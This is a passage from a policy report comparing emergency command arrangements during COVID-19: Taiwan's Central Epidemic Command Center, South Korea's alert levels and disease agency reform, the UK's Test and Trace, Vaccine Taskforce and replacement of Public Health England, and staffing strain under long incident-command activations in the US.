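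Officials had used the system twice for influenza before COVID-19. In April 2009 the vice premier became overall commander for the H1N1 pandemic, with the health minister as commander below, and 26 ministries and agencies took part. In April 2013, when a dangerous bird flu (H7N9) appeared in China, the head of the disease agency took command, and 23 ministries and agencies took part. Shiao and colleagues judge that both responses went smoothly, though they worked for Taiwan CDC and so were assessing their own employer. The two cases show that the commander's rank already varied with the threat.

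### Taiwan's three levels in 2020

The table sets out how the lead rose in each country.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Taiwan, level 3 | Chou Jih-haw, head of Taiwan CDC |
| 23 January | Taiwan, level 2 | Chen Shih-chung, health minister |
| 27 February | Taiwan, level 1 | Chen, reappointed by the premier |
| 20 January | South Korea, yellow | The disease agency, KCDC |
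| 27 January | South Korea, orange | KCDC for disease control, with a health ministry headquarters in support |
| 23 February | South Korea, red | The prime minister for the whole government, with KCDC still running disease control |

Taiwan opened the CECC a day before it confirmed its first case. At a meeting there that afternoon, the vice premier told every agency to support the health ministry "rapidly and fully", according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Taiwan CDC announces activation of Central Epidemic Command Center (CECC)* (2020). Two days after the first confirmed case, the government raised the CECC to level 2 because it now needed to involve ministries such as transport, labour and education.

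Taiwan did not follow its plan for level 1. Taiwan CDC's *Preparedness and Contingency Planning in Response to COVID-19 Epidemic* (2020) includes a table that lists a trigger and a commander for each level. The trigger for level 3 is community spread in Wuhan, for level 2 imported cases, and for level 1 community spread in Taiwan. The premier takes command at level 1. But the Taipei Times (2020) reported that Chen proposed level 1 after seeing other countries pass 1,000 cases in less than five days. Premier Su Tseng-chang agreed and kept Chen as commander. Asked why Su had not taken the job himself, a spokeswoman said that Taiwan's small number of local outbreaks showed Chen was the best person for it.

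The premier could depart from the table because it had no legal force. Its levels appear in neither Article 17 nor the CECC regulations. By 1 May the table had changed to match events. In the version in Taipei City Government's *各疫情等級對應之訪客管理原則* (2020), a set of rules on visits to residential care homes, the premier appoints the level 1 commander rather than filling the role himself.

It is unclear how far ahead officials wrote the table. The plan is dated 28 February, the day after Taiwan reached level 1, but much of the text is evidently older. It describes checks on direct flights from Wuhan, which had ended in January, and a testing capacity of about 400 samples a day, when Chen was already promising 2,450 for the following week. The H7N9 response of 2013 had also started at a numbered level with the agency head in command. The idea of escalating through numbered levels clearly predates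 COVID-19, but the exact triggers may have been only a few weeks old.

Su's deviation from the plan did little harm. Chen's staff kept the same leader, and the public heard on the same day who was in charge and why. Level 1 still had a practical effect, because deputy ministers from the other agencies now had to be on standby at the centre. The improvised hand-overs in Washington had none of these advantages.

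### South Korea's four colours

South Korea learned from its 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which infected 186 people and killed 38. Most caught it in hospitals, but the government refused to name the affected hospitals for 18 days after the first confirmed case. In about two weeks, the lead passed from the director of the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) to the vice health minister and then to the minister, while other parts of government set up their own headquarters. People complained that the country had no "control tower".

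The government then gave KCDC that role for infectious diseases. It raised the agency's director to the rank of vice minister and gave the agency a 24-hour emergency operations centre. A separate change to the law let regulators authorise new test kits quickly in an emergency.

KCDC works within a national system of four alert levels. Blue means a new disease has appeared abroad, and yellow means it has reached South Korea. Orange means limited spread inside the country, and red means spread through communities or nationwide. More of the government joins the response as the level rises. At yellow, KCDC opens a disease control headquarters. At orange, the health ministry adds one to organise support, and at red, the government can open a central disaster headquarters above both.

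South Korea's interior minister normally heads the central disaster headquarters, but the disaster law allows the prime minister to take over when a response needs the whole government. In late February 2020 Chung Sye-kyun became the first prime minister to do so, with the health and interior ministers as deputies. KCDC, still led by Jeong Eun-kyeong, continued to investigate cases, set testing policy and brief the public.

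The South Korean government did not act quickly despite its colour-coded alert levels. President Moon Jae-in said on 13 February that the outbreak would end before long. Five days later KCDC confirmed the first case in what became a huge cluster around a church in Daegu, and by the time Moon declared a red alert on 23 February the country had about 600 cases. With written alert levels, everyone knows what happens once a leader decides to escalate, but neither Taiwan nor South Korea had a rule that forced that decision.

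### How much did the written steps help?

Taiwan and South Korea both had few deaths in the first months of the pandemic. In late March 2020 Taiwan had 267 confirmed cases, 227 of them imported, and two deaths, according to *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020). South Korea, which had one of the first big outbreaks outside China, had just under 250 deaths by the end of April. The United Kingdom, whose population is less than a third larger than South Korea's, had more than 26,000 by then.

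Several other explanations compete with the chain of command for the credit.

**Recent epidemics.** Officials, doctors and the public in both countries remembered a frightening outbreak. The effect of this experience is the hardest to separate from that of the laws, because the same outbreaks led to the laws. But Taiwan CDC's *Prevention and Control of COVID-19 in Taiwan* reports that Taiwan was already inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The CECC was set up 20 days later, so it cannot explain those inspections, perhaps the most impressive early decision. Lin and colleagues put more weight on SARS, suspicion of information from China, and Taiwan's exclusion from the World Health Organization, which had led it to rely on itself.

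Taiwan, an island, closed its borders in stages, barring residents of Wuhan on 23 January, all Chinese visitors by 6 February and most other foreigners from 19 March. South Korea kept its borders largely open in the same weeks and barred only travellers from the province around Wuhan, so border closures can explain little of South Korea's success.

South Korean companies had a test authorised by 4 February, and laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day by early March. Testing on that scale surely helped in Daegu, but it does not explain Taiwan's results, because Taiwan reached a capacity of around 6,000 tests a day only by July.

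**Public compliance.** People in both countries wore masks early and mostly followed quarantine rules. It is hard to say how much of this was voluntary. Taiwan tracked quarantined people through their phones, sent police to look for those who left, and fined them.

New Zealand is another reason for caution. It did very well in 2020 with arrangements it built during the emergency, so escalation rules written in advance were evidently not necessary for a good result.

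Taiwan's mask supply is the best evidence that its command structure itself made a difference. The government banned exports on 24 January, the day after the move to level 2, and soon took control of domestic production and rationed masks through the health insurance system. It paid for 60 new production lines and sent military personnel to help run them. Lin and colleagues report that daily output rose from 2.44 million masks on 22 January to 13 million in early March. The effort involved the economics ministry, the armed forces, the health insurer and private manufacturers, and a health ministry struggles to organise that kind of work through requests alone. In the United States, by contrast, states were bidding against each other for masks a few weeks later.

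Even here, Su and the vice premier were closely involved, and a determined cabinet might have managed it without the CECC. Most detailed accounts of the CECC also come from Taiwan CDC and its parent ministry, which had little reason to dwell on confusion inside the CECC. The written steps probably prevented days of delay and much argument over who was in charge, but the death figures cannot show how many lives that saved.

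### Taiwan's outbreak of May 2021

Taiwan had recorded only 1,231 cases and 12 deaths when it tightened its rules in mid-May 2021, according to Taiwan Today. By 6 April 2022 it had recorded 25,225 cases and 853 deaths, the health ministry told legislators, and most of those deaths came from the outbreak that began in May 2021. The CECC was at level 1 throughout, so Taiwan had the same law, commander and command centre both when its record was among the world's best and during the serious outbreak that followed.

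Patient numbers rose sharply in Taipei and the surrounding city of New Taipei, straining hospitals, which cleared wards on the CECC's orders, according to a September 2022 article in Taiwan CDC's journal. The power to give those orders was a benefit of the system. The CECC seems to have been less prepared to work with local governments. It held the first of its daily national meetings with city and county officials on 20 May 2021, 16 months after it opened, according to the Taipei Times (2021). They agreed there that local governments would find the places where the virus was spreading and set up testing sites in them. The Act already required local governments to obey, but that duty alone did not give mayors a way to tell the central government what was going wrong.

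The vaccine shortage was worse. A commander can requisition mask factories in Taiwan, but that power does not extend to vaccine factories abroad. udn (2021) reported that about 70,000 doses remained when a shipment of 410,400 arrived on 19 May through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. Including the roughly 245,000 doses already given, Taiwan had received about three doses for every 100 people.

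### Broad powers with no end date

Lawyers worried about the powers that let the CECC act quickly. Taiwan's Constitutional Court had upheld the quarantine measures used against SARS, but warned that the law needed a reasonable limit on how long officials could hold people, and a way to appeal. On 25 February 2020 the legislature nevertheless passed a Special Act, whose Article 7 allowed the CECC's commander to take whatever measures were "necessary" for disease control. Lin and colleagues accept that Taiwan's measures were largely effective and popular, but object that such wide discretion for health officials can bend basic legal principles, and that emergency measures tend to become normal.

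Fifteen years of preparation had produced a detailed law, but five weeks into the emergency ministers thought it was not enough and wanted the Special Act. Some of the Act dealt with money, which nobody could have fixed in advance. But it also included a general power to do what is necessary, which is much easier to draft carefully before an emergency than during one.

By August 2021 the opposition had taken up the complaint. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Arthur Chen, a former legislator speaking for a think tank close to the opposition Kuomintang, said the legislature had almost no control over a relief fund of NT$840 billion (about US$30 billion). He said that only one legislative committee could oversee the CECC, and that the government should give measures that had become routine a proper legal basis. Chen was a political opponent of the government, but he was right about the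 design, because nothing in the CECC regulations makes the centre expire. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that it closed on 1 May 2023, its 1,197th day, after its commander obtained the premier's agreement. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *2024 Taiwan Health and Welfare Report* (2024) still describes three levels, with the cabinet deciding whether to disband the centre.

### The Korean agency and its ministry

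In South Korea, the tension was between the disease agency, KCDC, and the health ministry it belonged to. KCDC led on disease control but did not control its own staffing or budget. In June 2020 the government published a plan to strengthen KCDC by making it a separate agency. But the plan would also have moved KCDC's research institute to the ministry, leaving the new agency with fewer people and less money. Infectious disease experts protested, and within days President Moon ordered a rethink.

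The institute stayed, and on 12 September 2020 KCDC became the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA). Jeong was its first commissioner, and the agency had authority over its own personnel and budget. The ministry also gained a second vice minister, for health.

The dispute is a useful warning because it happened when KCDC was at its most popular, after performing well that spring. A plan can name an agency as the control tower while the agency's parent ministry keeps the power to shrink it. A capacity check should therefore cover who can change the lead agency's staff and budget, as well as their current size.

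### Features another country could copy

The easiest features to adopt need no legislation. Any government could require each department to name a deputy head for the command centre, keep a rota and a contact list, and log the orders it receives. It could also publish a list of each department's tasks, as Taiwan does in its Act. In the United States, FEMA's managers could have consulted such a list when they did not know who was responsible for which tasks.

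The commander's power over other departments is harder to copy. In the United States, Congress could authorize a health secretary to assign and pay for other departments' work, but it could not let the secretary command the states the way Taiwan's law lets the commander command local governments. In the United Kingdom, the power would fit Hallett's proposal for the Cabinet Office.

The ladder itself is worth copying with three changes. Each would fix a weakness that appeared in 2020 or later:

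1. **A deadline for deciding.** As in the hand-over clause for Washington, a trigger obliges the head of government to decide within three days. In South Korea, this would have brought the decision on a red alert forward only if someone had set the trigger lower than a cluster of hundreds.
2. **A named commander at each level, and a named person who can substitute another.** Su's choice of Chen would then have followed the plan.
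3. **An end date.** The command and its special powers lapse after 90 days unless the legislature renews them. Taiwan's government would have had to ask for about a dozen renewals, and legislators could have demanded an account of the relief fund each time.

At every level, the disease agency should keep the same written duties, such as surveillance, testing policy and public health advice. Its staff then know that when the commander changes, they should continue their current work and send their reports to the new commander.

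## Deciding whether to create new bodies during an emergency: the UK record

In September 2020 South Korea gave its disease agency more independence. A month earlier, on 18 August, the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, had announced that he would abolish Public Health England (PHE), the agency that did the same job in England. By then the government had already created two other bodies to do work that existing ones might have done. NHS Test and Trace ran coronavirus testing and contact tracing in England, and the Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines for the whole of the UK. (The Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, which came at about the same time, coordinated departments and delivered nothing itself.)

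| | NHS Test and Trace | Vaccine Taskforce | Replacement of PHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Test people, trace their contacts and get both to isolate | Secure vaccines for the UK | Put disease control, testing and tracing in one agency |
| **Reporting line** | Part of the health department, but its head at first reported to the prime minister and cabinet secretary | Part of the business department, but its chair reported to the prime minister | An agency of the health department |
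| **Head** | Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, without open competition | Kate Bingham, a biotech investor, without open competition | Harding for the interim, then Jenny Harries, a public health doctor |
| **Budget** | £37 billion over two years, of which it spent over £25 billion | £2.9 billion for the first five contracts | Mostly inherited |
| **Staff** | Outsourced call centres and about 2,500 consultants at one point | A small team of officials and industry specialists | Transferred from PHE and Test and Trace |
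| **Existing bodies** | New laboratories and call centres beside the old ones | Relied on universities, drug companies, the regulator and the NHS | Closed one and absorbed another |
| **Result** | Very large testing capacity, little clear effect on the spread | Vaccinations from December 2020 | Fully open in October 2021 |

### Test and Trace: a second system beside the first

England quickly needed much more capacity for testing and contact tracing, and PHE could not have traced contacts on the scale required. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers estimated that PHE could handle five new cases a week, perhaps rising to 50. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the Inquiry's report on testing, the UK had a reliable test by January, but nobody was coordinating the country's laboratories, and officials stopped most community testing in March.

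The UK may not have needed a new organisation to provide the capacity for testing and contact tracing. Councils already employed public health staff who traced contacts in outbreaks of food poisoning and sexually transmitted infections, and universities and hospitals had laboratories. Ministers chose to build a national system instead. Harding took charge in early May, and the service opened on 28 May with up to 18,000 call handlers from the outsourcing companies Serco and Sitel.

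Opening a programme of that size in three weeks was impressive, but the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found that early that summer call handlers were spending as little as 1% of their paid hours on tracing. In August the programme cut 6,000 of them and began passing people it could not reach to councils. Bridget Smith, who leads the Liberal Democrats in the Local Government Association, writes in *Public health is a trusted partner* (2026) that local tracers then used doorstep visits and their knowledge of the area to find people the national system had missed. Smith speaks for councils, which want more money and a larger role, but the Inquiry reached a similar conclusion. According to *Covid Inquiry* (Eichler, 2026), the Inquiry's report of 19 November 2026 criticises the four UK governments for failing to work with existing laboratories and with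 councils that knew how to trace contacts.

The programme did much better on testing. Capacity rose from almost none at the start of 2020 to the target of 500,000 tests a day by the end of October. Even so, laboratories predictably ran short in September, when schools reopened and more people had coughs.

In its first financial year the programme spent £13.5 billion of its £22.2 billion budget, according to auditors' figures that are less familiar than the £37 billion headline. It underspent largely because it did less testing than it had budgeted for, though most of the spending still went on tests rather than tracing. The programme relied heavily on contractors throughout, and in February 2021 it was still paying its consultants an average of about £1,100 a day.

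In March 2021 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, called the cost of Test and Trace "unimaginable" and found no clear evidence of the programme's overall effect. That October the committee concluded that the programme had not achieved its main objective, which was to break chains of transmission and let people return to a more normal life. The scientific advisers had written in September 2020 that its effect on transmission was marginal. The health department's modelling estimated a much larger effect, but it compared the programme with a scenario in which nobody tested, traced or isolated, when some people with a fever would have stayed at home anyway.

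The Inquiry's verdict is closer to the committee's than to the department's. It found that the UK was "simply not prepared" to test and trace at the scale or speed required, and that the virus spread virtually unchecked for three months. But Test and Trace did not exist for most of those months, so the people who had not prepared a system before 2020 are partly responsible for this failure.

### The Vaccine Taskforce: new buyers for an old industry

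Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in a witness statement that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wanted a team outside the health department to work only on finding, buying and helping to manufacture vaccines. The business department hosted the team, which the government announced in April 2020.

The first version consisted of a few civil servants with little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry, and by Bingham's account it was not very good. Vallance then brought in an advisory board of clinicians, manufacturing specialists and regulatory experts because, as Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it had become clear that Whitehall lacked those skills. Bingham became chair on 16 May and agreed to serve for about six months. Clive Dix joined from one of the biotech companies he had run, to choose which vaccines to back.

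The Taskforce bought vaccines before anyone knew which would work. By December 2020 it had five contracts for up to 267 million doses, and agreements in principle for two more vaccines. The seven vaccines used four technologies. The government had committed hundreds of millions of pounds that it would not get back if the trials failed, and some of the purchases did fail. In September 2021, ministers cancelled the order with Valneva, a French company that was building up production in Scotland.

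On 8 December 2020 the UK became the first country in Europe to begin vaccinating. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which accompanied the Inquiry's vaccines report of April 2026, Hallett attributes this success partly to the Taskforce and to the willingness to fund vaccines before knowing whether they would work. She also cites an estimate that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023.

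The Taskforce deserves credit for only some of those lives, because the UK would still have had vaccines without it, though probably later and with fewer doses in the first months. EU countries bought more slowly and were well behind in the spring of 2021, but had largely caught up by the end of the summer. The early start in December also owed a lot to the medicines regulator, which authorised the Pfizer vaccine 19 days before the EU did. The first reason on Hallett's list is decades of research. The Taskforce itself probably contributed a few months' advantage during a very deadly winter and spring, which is still a remarkable return on a few billion pounds.

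In December 2020 the Taskforce sent ministers a report calling for a permanent system to develop and make vaccines. Bingham left that month, and Dix left in April 2021. Wise (2024) reported in the *BMJ* that the public first saw the report in February 2024, when Dix gave it to a parliamentary committee. By then the government had disbanded the Taskforce, split its work between other bodies, and sold the national vaccine manufacturing centre it had been paying to build. A temporary body has to end, but nobody had settled who would keep its contacts and skills. In 2026 Hallett was still warning that the UK must not let this capability "wither".

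### Why did one work better than the other?

Several of the usual explanations for the difference are weaker than they look. Each involves something the Taskforce had and Test and Trace lacked.

Both the Taskforce and Test and Trace had a direct line to the prime minister, so this cannot explain the difference between them. It may still have been necessary for the Taskforce, which needed quick agreement from the Treasury. For Test and Trace it had an obvious drawback, because the health department's top official was accountable for money spent by someone who reported to somebody else.

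**A clear aim** helps, but Test and Trace had clear aims as well. Its clearest was a number of tests per day, but the purpose of testing was to reduce infections. Officials more or less met the testing target without reducing infections as intended. The Taskforce's aim was also broader than its admirers tend to remember, and included helping other countries get vaccines and preparing the UK for the next pandemic. It did best on the part of its aim that could be measured in doses.

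**Expert leadership.** The Taskforce existed for a month before Bingham joined, which allows a decent before-and-after comparison. It is stronger evidence for the value of the advisory board than for the value of the chair. The government announced a deal for 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine on 17 May, one day after Bingham's start date, so other people must have done most of the groundwork for the UK's largest order. Bingham and Dix mattered more in choosing the rest of the portfolio and persuading companies to deal with a fairly small customer.

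Harding had run a large consumer business, which was a reasonable qualification for setting up call centres and test sites. But in May 2020 the programme was short of people who could persuade frightened families to name their contacts, while people who could run call centres were not scarce. The people with the skills it lacked worked for councils.

Ministers skipped open competition for both heads, so the way they were chosen does not explain why the two bodies' results differed. Bingham was married to a Treasury minister and Harding was a Conservative peer. Dix says in his statement that Bingham handled his appointment and that he does not know what the process involved. If the vaccines had failed, the newspapers would have written about Bingham's and Dix's appointments much as they wrote about Harding's. Speed is a fair reason for skipping a competition, but not for failing to publish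 who chose the person and what interests that person declared.

Test and Trace spent several times as much as the Taskforce had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020, so the amount of funding does not explain the Taskforce's better results. The important difference is whether the money could buy independent chances of success. If each of seven vaccines independently had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Tracing works only if an infected person gets tested, that person names their contacts, tracers reach those contacts, and the contacts stay at home. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41%.

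These percentages are only illustrative, and the vaccines were not fully independent, because most targeted the same protein. But even perfect testing would raise the 41% only to 51%, which shows why spending more on one link, as Test and Trace did with testing, achieves so little.

Vaccination also depended on local delivery. About 132 million doses were given across the UK in 2021, and the Taskforce left this work to the GPs, hospitals and pharmacies that gave flu vaccines every winter. Test and Trace set up its own delivery system alongside people who were already doing the work. It is therefore useful to distinguish new bodies that hand a product to an existing local service from those that compete with one.

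If England had used local teams from May, it would probably have found more contacts and wasted less money, but this seems unlikely to have prevented the second wave. Wales built its contact tracing around councils and health boards from the beginning and still needed a firebreak lockdown in October 2020.

Test and Trace had a harder task than the vaccine programme, and this deserves more weight than it usually gets. People who accepted a vaccine got protection in return, while those who answered a tracer's call faced up to two weeks at home and, in the summer of 2020, often lost wages as well. A £500 payment for people on low incomes arrived only at the end of September, four months after the service opened. The Inquiry found that people told to isolate felt let down and that targeted help came too late. Harding, who ran the service, could not set sick pay, because other departments and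 the Treasury were responsible for it. Thomas was already arguing in March 2021 that Test and Trace suffered from gaps in policy as well as operational problems.

Medicines are another reason not to credit the taskforce format by itself. The UK also had an Antivirals Taskforce, which eventually bought two oral treatments. In January 2025 Clinically Vulnerable Families, a campaign group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that one of them, Paxlovid, was unsuitable for many of the people who most needed it because it reacts with common medicines. The most important drug discovery of the pandemic, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, came from RECOVERY, a trial that Oxford researchers ran through ordinary NHS hospitals. It didn't require a new government agency. Hallett puts the number of lives saved by March 2021 at 22,000 in the UK and a million worldwide.

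On balance, the Taskforce had both an easier task and a better design, and it is hard to separate their effects. Swapping the two leaders would probably have made vaccine buying worse without improving tracing much.

### Abolishing Public Health England in the middle of it

Hancock argued that PHE should be replaced because England needed one institution devoted to infectious disease, with both scientific expertise and the scale to respond to a pandemic. PHE, created in 2013, also worked on obesity, smoking and many other issues. The new body would combine PHE's disease control work with Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a unit set up only a few months earlier to analyse data on outbreaks.

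Hancock's argument has some merit, because PHE had been too small and by August England had two organisations tracing contacts. But ministers had created the second one in May, so the merger partly corrected their own earlier decision. PHE was also an executive agency of Hancock's department, so he could already direct it and ask for a larger budget for it. He did not have to close it to fix any of the problems he described.

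Critics objected mainly to the timing. Richard Murray, head of the King's Fund, a health think tank, said PHE seemed to have been "found guilty without a trial". PHE staff learned of the plan from a Sunday newspaper, two days before Hancock's speech, and had to keep working on the pandemic while wondering who would employ them. Those who worked on obesity and smoking waited about seven months to hear where their work would go.

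Ministers also put Harding in charge of the replacement while she was still running Test and Trace. In February 2022 the High Court ruled that Hancock had breached his legal duty to consider equality when deciding how to make this appointment.

Ministers eventually named the new body the UK Health Security Agency. It was set up in April 2021 and took over fully on 1 October, more than 13 months after it was announced. England's second wave, its worst winter and most of its vaccinations came between the announcement and the full takeover. The agency's finances were so disordered that the government's auditor could not give an opinion on its first set of accounts.

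It is unclear how much the reorganisation harmed the response, because nobody can say how many hours PHE's managers spent on transfer plans in November 2020 or how they would otherwise have used that time. The lack of any benefit that winter is clearer, because the new agency did not exist yet.

South Korea's change that September shows that reorganising an agency in mid-pandemic is not always a mistake. The agency kept the same leader and duties, and the government gave more powers to a body that people trusted. In England, by contrast, managers had to prepare to close the body they were running.

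### When a new body is worth its start-up time

Every new body starts by hiring people, working out who does what and making mistakes that an older organisation has already made. A vaccine buyer had time for this. Trials would run until at least the autumn of 2020, so a month without a chair in the spring did little harm. Contact tracing was more urgent, because it was most useful when there were few cases and became harder with every week spent preparing.

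Before announcing a new body in an emergency, a government should be able to answer yes to all of these:

1. **Has a capacity check shown that no existing body could do the job with more money and staff?** For vaccine buying, the answer was yes, because the missing skill was outside government. For tracing, nobody seems to have asked councils the question properly.
2. **Will the new body be working before the need for it peaks?** If not, the old one has to carry on at full strength in the meantime, with its funding and its leaders' jobs secure.
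3. **Can it finish its part without running everyone else's?** A short written list should say what it will not do and which service takes over from there. The Taskforce could hand over doses. Test and Trace needed sick pay, council staff and the public's goodwill.
4. **Does its head have the skill that is actually scarce?** Ministers should publish how they chose the person and any interests within a week.
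5. **Does it have an end date and a named heir?** The heir should get the staff, contracts and records, and should second a few people to the new body from the first month.

The Vaccine Taskforce passes the first four questions, except for the requirement to publish a note, and fails the fifth. The Test and Trace laboratories nearly pass, because England needed far more testing than anyone could then provide, but they should have worked with the existing laboratories. The call centres fail the first and third questions. Replacing PHE fails the second so clearly that ministers should have postponed it until at least after the winter.

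When a proposal fails, the usual alternative is to expand what exists. For tracing, this would have meant sending money and temporary staff to council teams in April 2020, with one national team for data and for cases that crossed council boundaries. Councils would have struggled too, because they vary a lot in size and skill, whereas a national call centre can move staff to wherever cases are rising. Directors of public health now want something in between. Their association welcomes a single UK-wide system provided that it defines local roles from the start and shares data down to postcode level (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*).

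A government can also train officials in advance instead of preparing an organisation. The Inquiry's procurement report of July 2026 criticised the "misguided" VIP lane, a fast track that officials improvised in 2020 for suppliers of protective equipment recommended by politicians and others. It called for a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026). These officials could join an existing department or staff a new one, so ministers would not have to decide years ahead which they will need. Such a pool would also have given the Vaccine Taskforce's first team someone with experience of urgent buying.

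## Organising command for an emergency that lasts years

The people running an emergency response get tired, whether the government expands an old body or builds a new one. Most American agencies organise their response under the incident command system, which fire services designed for wildfires. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies had to keep the system running for months or years.

### How the incident command system works

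In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed 700 buildings in 13 days. The fire agencies tried to cooperate but struggled to communicate and coordinate, according to *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a history by FIRESCOPE, the joint programme that developed the system. Congress funded research into a better method, and in 1976 the agencies agreed on common terms and procedures. By 1981 the major fire agencies in Southern California were using the Incident Command System widely, and increasingly for incidents other than fires.

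The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the faults that the designers wanted to fix. Too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies had different structures and vocabularies, and often nobody had stated what the response was trying to achieve. The system deals with these in five steps:

1. One commander takes charge, chosen for qualifications and experience, and sets the objectives.
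2. Four sections report to the commander. Operations does the work on the ground, planning tracks events and people, logistics finds supplies and transport, and finance handles contracts, hours and claims.
3. Each supervisor has at most about five people. When a team outgrows that, the supervisor splits it and adds a tier.
4. Everyone works from one written plan that covers a short period, often 12 or 24 hours. The commander sets objectives, operations proposes how to meet them, logistics checks what is available, planning writes it all down, and the commander approves it. Supervisors brief the next shift, and the cycle starts again.
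5. If several agencies share authority, their leaders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives and priorities, as the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System* explains. Each worker still has only one supervisor.

The planning section can also include a demobilisation unit, which works out how to send everyone home.

### Where a pandemic does not fit

FEMA's main aid programmes assume a sudden hazard in a defined area, as Lee and colleagues note. A wildfire is such a hazard, with an edge that a commander can map. In 2020, however, the agency was managing 57 major disaster declarations for COVID-19 at once.

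Fire commanders can also bring in crews from places without fires, but in 2020 every state was short of both people and supplies. FEMA had 43 open disasters and more than 5,000 staff in the field before it opened its national coordination centre for the pandemic. Many of the centre's usual staff could not work 12-hour shifts in person because of the virus.

The system's users also expect to go home within weeks. For each disaster, FEMA sets an "incident period", the time during which the damage happened. Most last days or weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), but the COVID-19 incident period lasted more than three years, the longest in FEMA's history.

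The last assumption is that the commander's choices are technical. Most people will accept an experienced firefighter's view of where to cut a firebreak. But when schools stay closed for another month, children lose education so that fewer people are infected, and expertise in incident management is not enough to decide whether that is worth it.

### How many people one structure needs

If every supervisor oversees five people, in three tiers below the commander, the structure has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 posts. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so the whole structure needs about 655 staff. If leave, illness and training take up 15% of their time, it needs about 770.

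Emergency centres can get through the first few weeks with far fewer people by ignoring the 40-hour limit. If two people cover each post in daily 12-hour shifts, 312 are enough, but each works 84 hours a week.

Closing at night reduces staffing needs more than any other single change. Covering 12 hours a day, seven days a week, takes 2.1 people per post, or about 328 people in total.

Few centres fill every post all night, so 655 is probably too high for most of them. But it is close to the number at FEMA, where about 680 people are on the rosters for the national coordination centre at any time, on top of their regular jobs.

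### What long activations did to staff

FEMA's national centre began work on the pandemic on 5 March 2020 and went to Level 1 on 19 March. A disaster researcher told Connecticut Public (2020) that Level 1 means round-the-clock staffing and Level 2 means staffing for 12 hours a day. FEMA counts 168 days at Level 1. The previous record was 76 days, in the 2017 hurricane season. A longer count of 426 days, to May 2021, probably includes months at a lower level. The centre was still active in February 2022.

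FEMA's review found that the teams tracking events and finding resources were understaffed and had high turnover, partly from burnout. Postings normally lasted 30 days, but managers struggled to keep to this because they had too few replacements. Supervisors elsewhere in FEMA were reluctant to release staff for postings of unspecified length, and specifying an end date might have reduced this reluctance. In a June survey, 20% of respondents did not think the work was shared evenly enough to avoid burnout, a lower share than the complaints about morale would suggest.

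FEMA trained 214 extra people for the centre between March and May, and 153 of them joined its rosters. All 68 who started in the section that finds resources joined, but only 5 of the 37 who started in planning did. FEMA therefore did little to strengthen the planning section, whose staff have to think about the next month.

The strain on FEMA's staff lasted beyond the pandemic's first year. GAO reported that FEMA began the 2022 fiscal year with about 11,400 disaster staff against a target of 17,670. FEMA officials blamed burnout and departures caused by COVID-19 duties and a rising number of other disasters. The pandemic worsened a staffing shortage that FEMA had been trying to fix since 2019.

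FEMA's job also grew. By the end of 2020 it had added lost wages, emergency food and testing to its usual work, and vaccination sites followed in 2021. FEMA (2021) put the lost wages payments alone at $42.5 billion, nearly half of what it had spent on the pandemic by the end of 2021. Presidents ordered much of this expansion and people needed the help, so "mission creep" is a slightly unfair name for it. But each new task added to the workload of an agency that also handled a record 230 emergency and disaster declarations in 2020.

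CDC ran its COVID-19 emergency operation from January 2020 to August 2023, according to its list of activations (CDC 2026). It had run its H1N1 operation for about 11 months and its Ebola and Zika operations for about 20 months each. Its polio operation has been open since December 2011. Excluding polio, CDC had at least one emergency operation open continuously from July 2014 to September 2018. Long emergency operations were therefore normal at CDC well before COVID-19, and its staffing rules should have reflected that.

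For its COVID-19 response, CDC borrowed people from its other programmes for 30 to 60 days at a time, including people to lead the response. In a September 2022 review of itself, based on about 120 interviews with staff, former staff and outside partners, CDC found that relying on borrowed staff often led to changing priorities, a lack of continuity and people with the wrong skills for their posts. CDC's *Readiness Report* (2023) counts 3,307 staff and 3.8 million hours on COVID-19 in 2022, the third year of the response, equivalent to about 1,840 full-time jobs. Another 1,400 staff worked on mpox that year.

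Wisconsin opened its state operations centre on 12 March 2020 and still had it open a year later, its longest activation ever, according to the Wisconsin Department of Military Affairs' *Wisconsin Emergency Management reflects on longest emergency activation in state history*. Local departments had fewer people to rotate. In Durham County, North Carolina, the health department tracked cases seven days a week from March to September 2020, and for more than a year staff did pandemic work on top of their normal jobs. *Local Government Approaches to Combating COVID-19 Inequities*, the department's own account, describes significant burnout and turnover, and contractors took on only some of the extra work.

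Between March 2020 and August 2021, 51 local health department heads and local health officers in Kansas left their jobs because of the pandemic (Cain, Hunt and colleagues, 2022, *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*). A plan that names a local health officer as commander should assume that someone else will hold the job by the second year.

Other health work suffered too. In northern Queensland, Australia, public health units moved staff from mosquito control and sexual health to COVID-19 for at least the first 12 months. Managers had a list of potential contact tracers, but an interviewee in *Hospitals respond to demand. Public health needs to respond to risk* said it was "almost impossible" to get them released when hospitals could not reduce services. A list of reserve staff is therefore useful only if their employers have agreed to release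 them.

In *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, staff of England's public health agency said that shortages had come up after every earlier incident, but that the agency had never really dealt with them.

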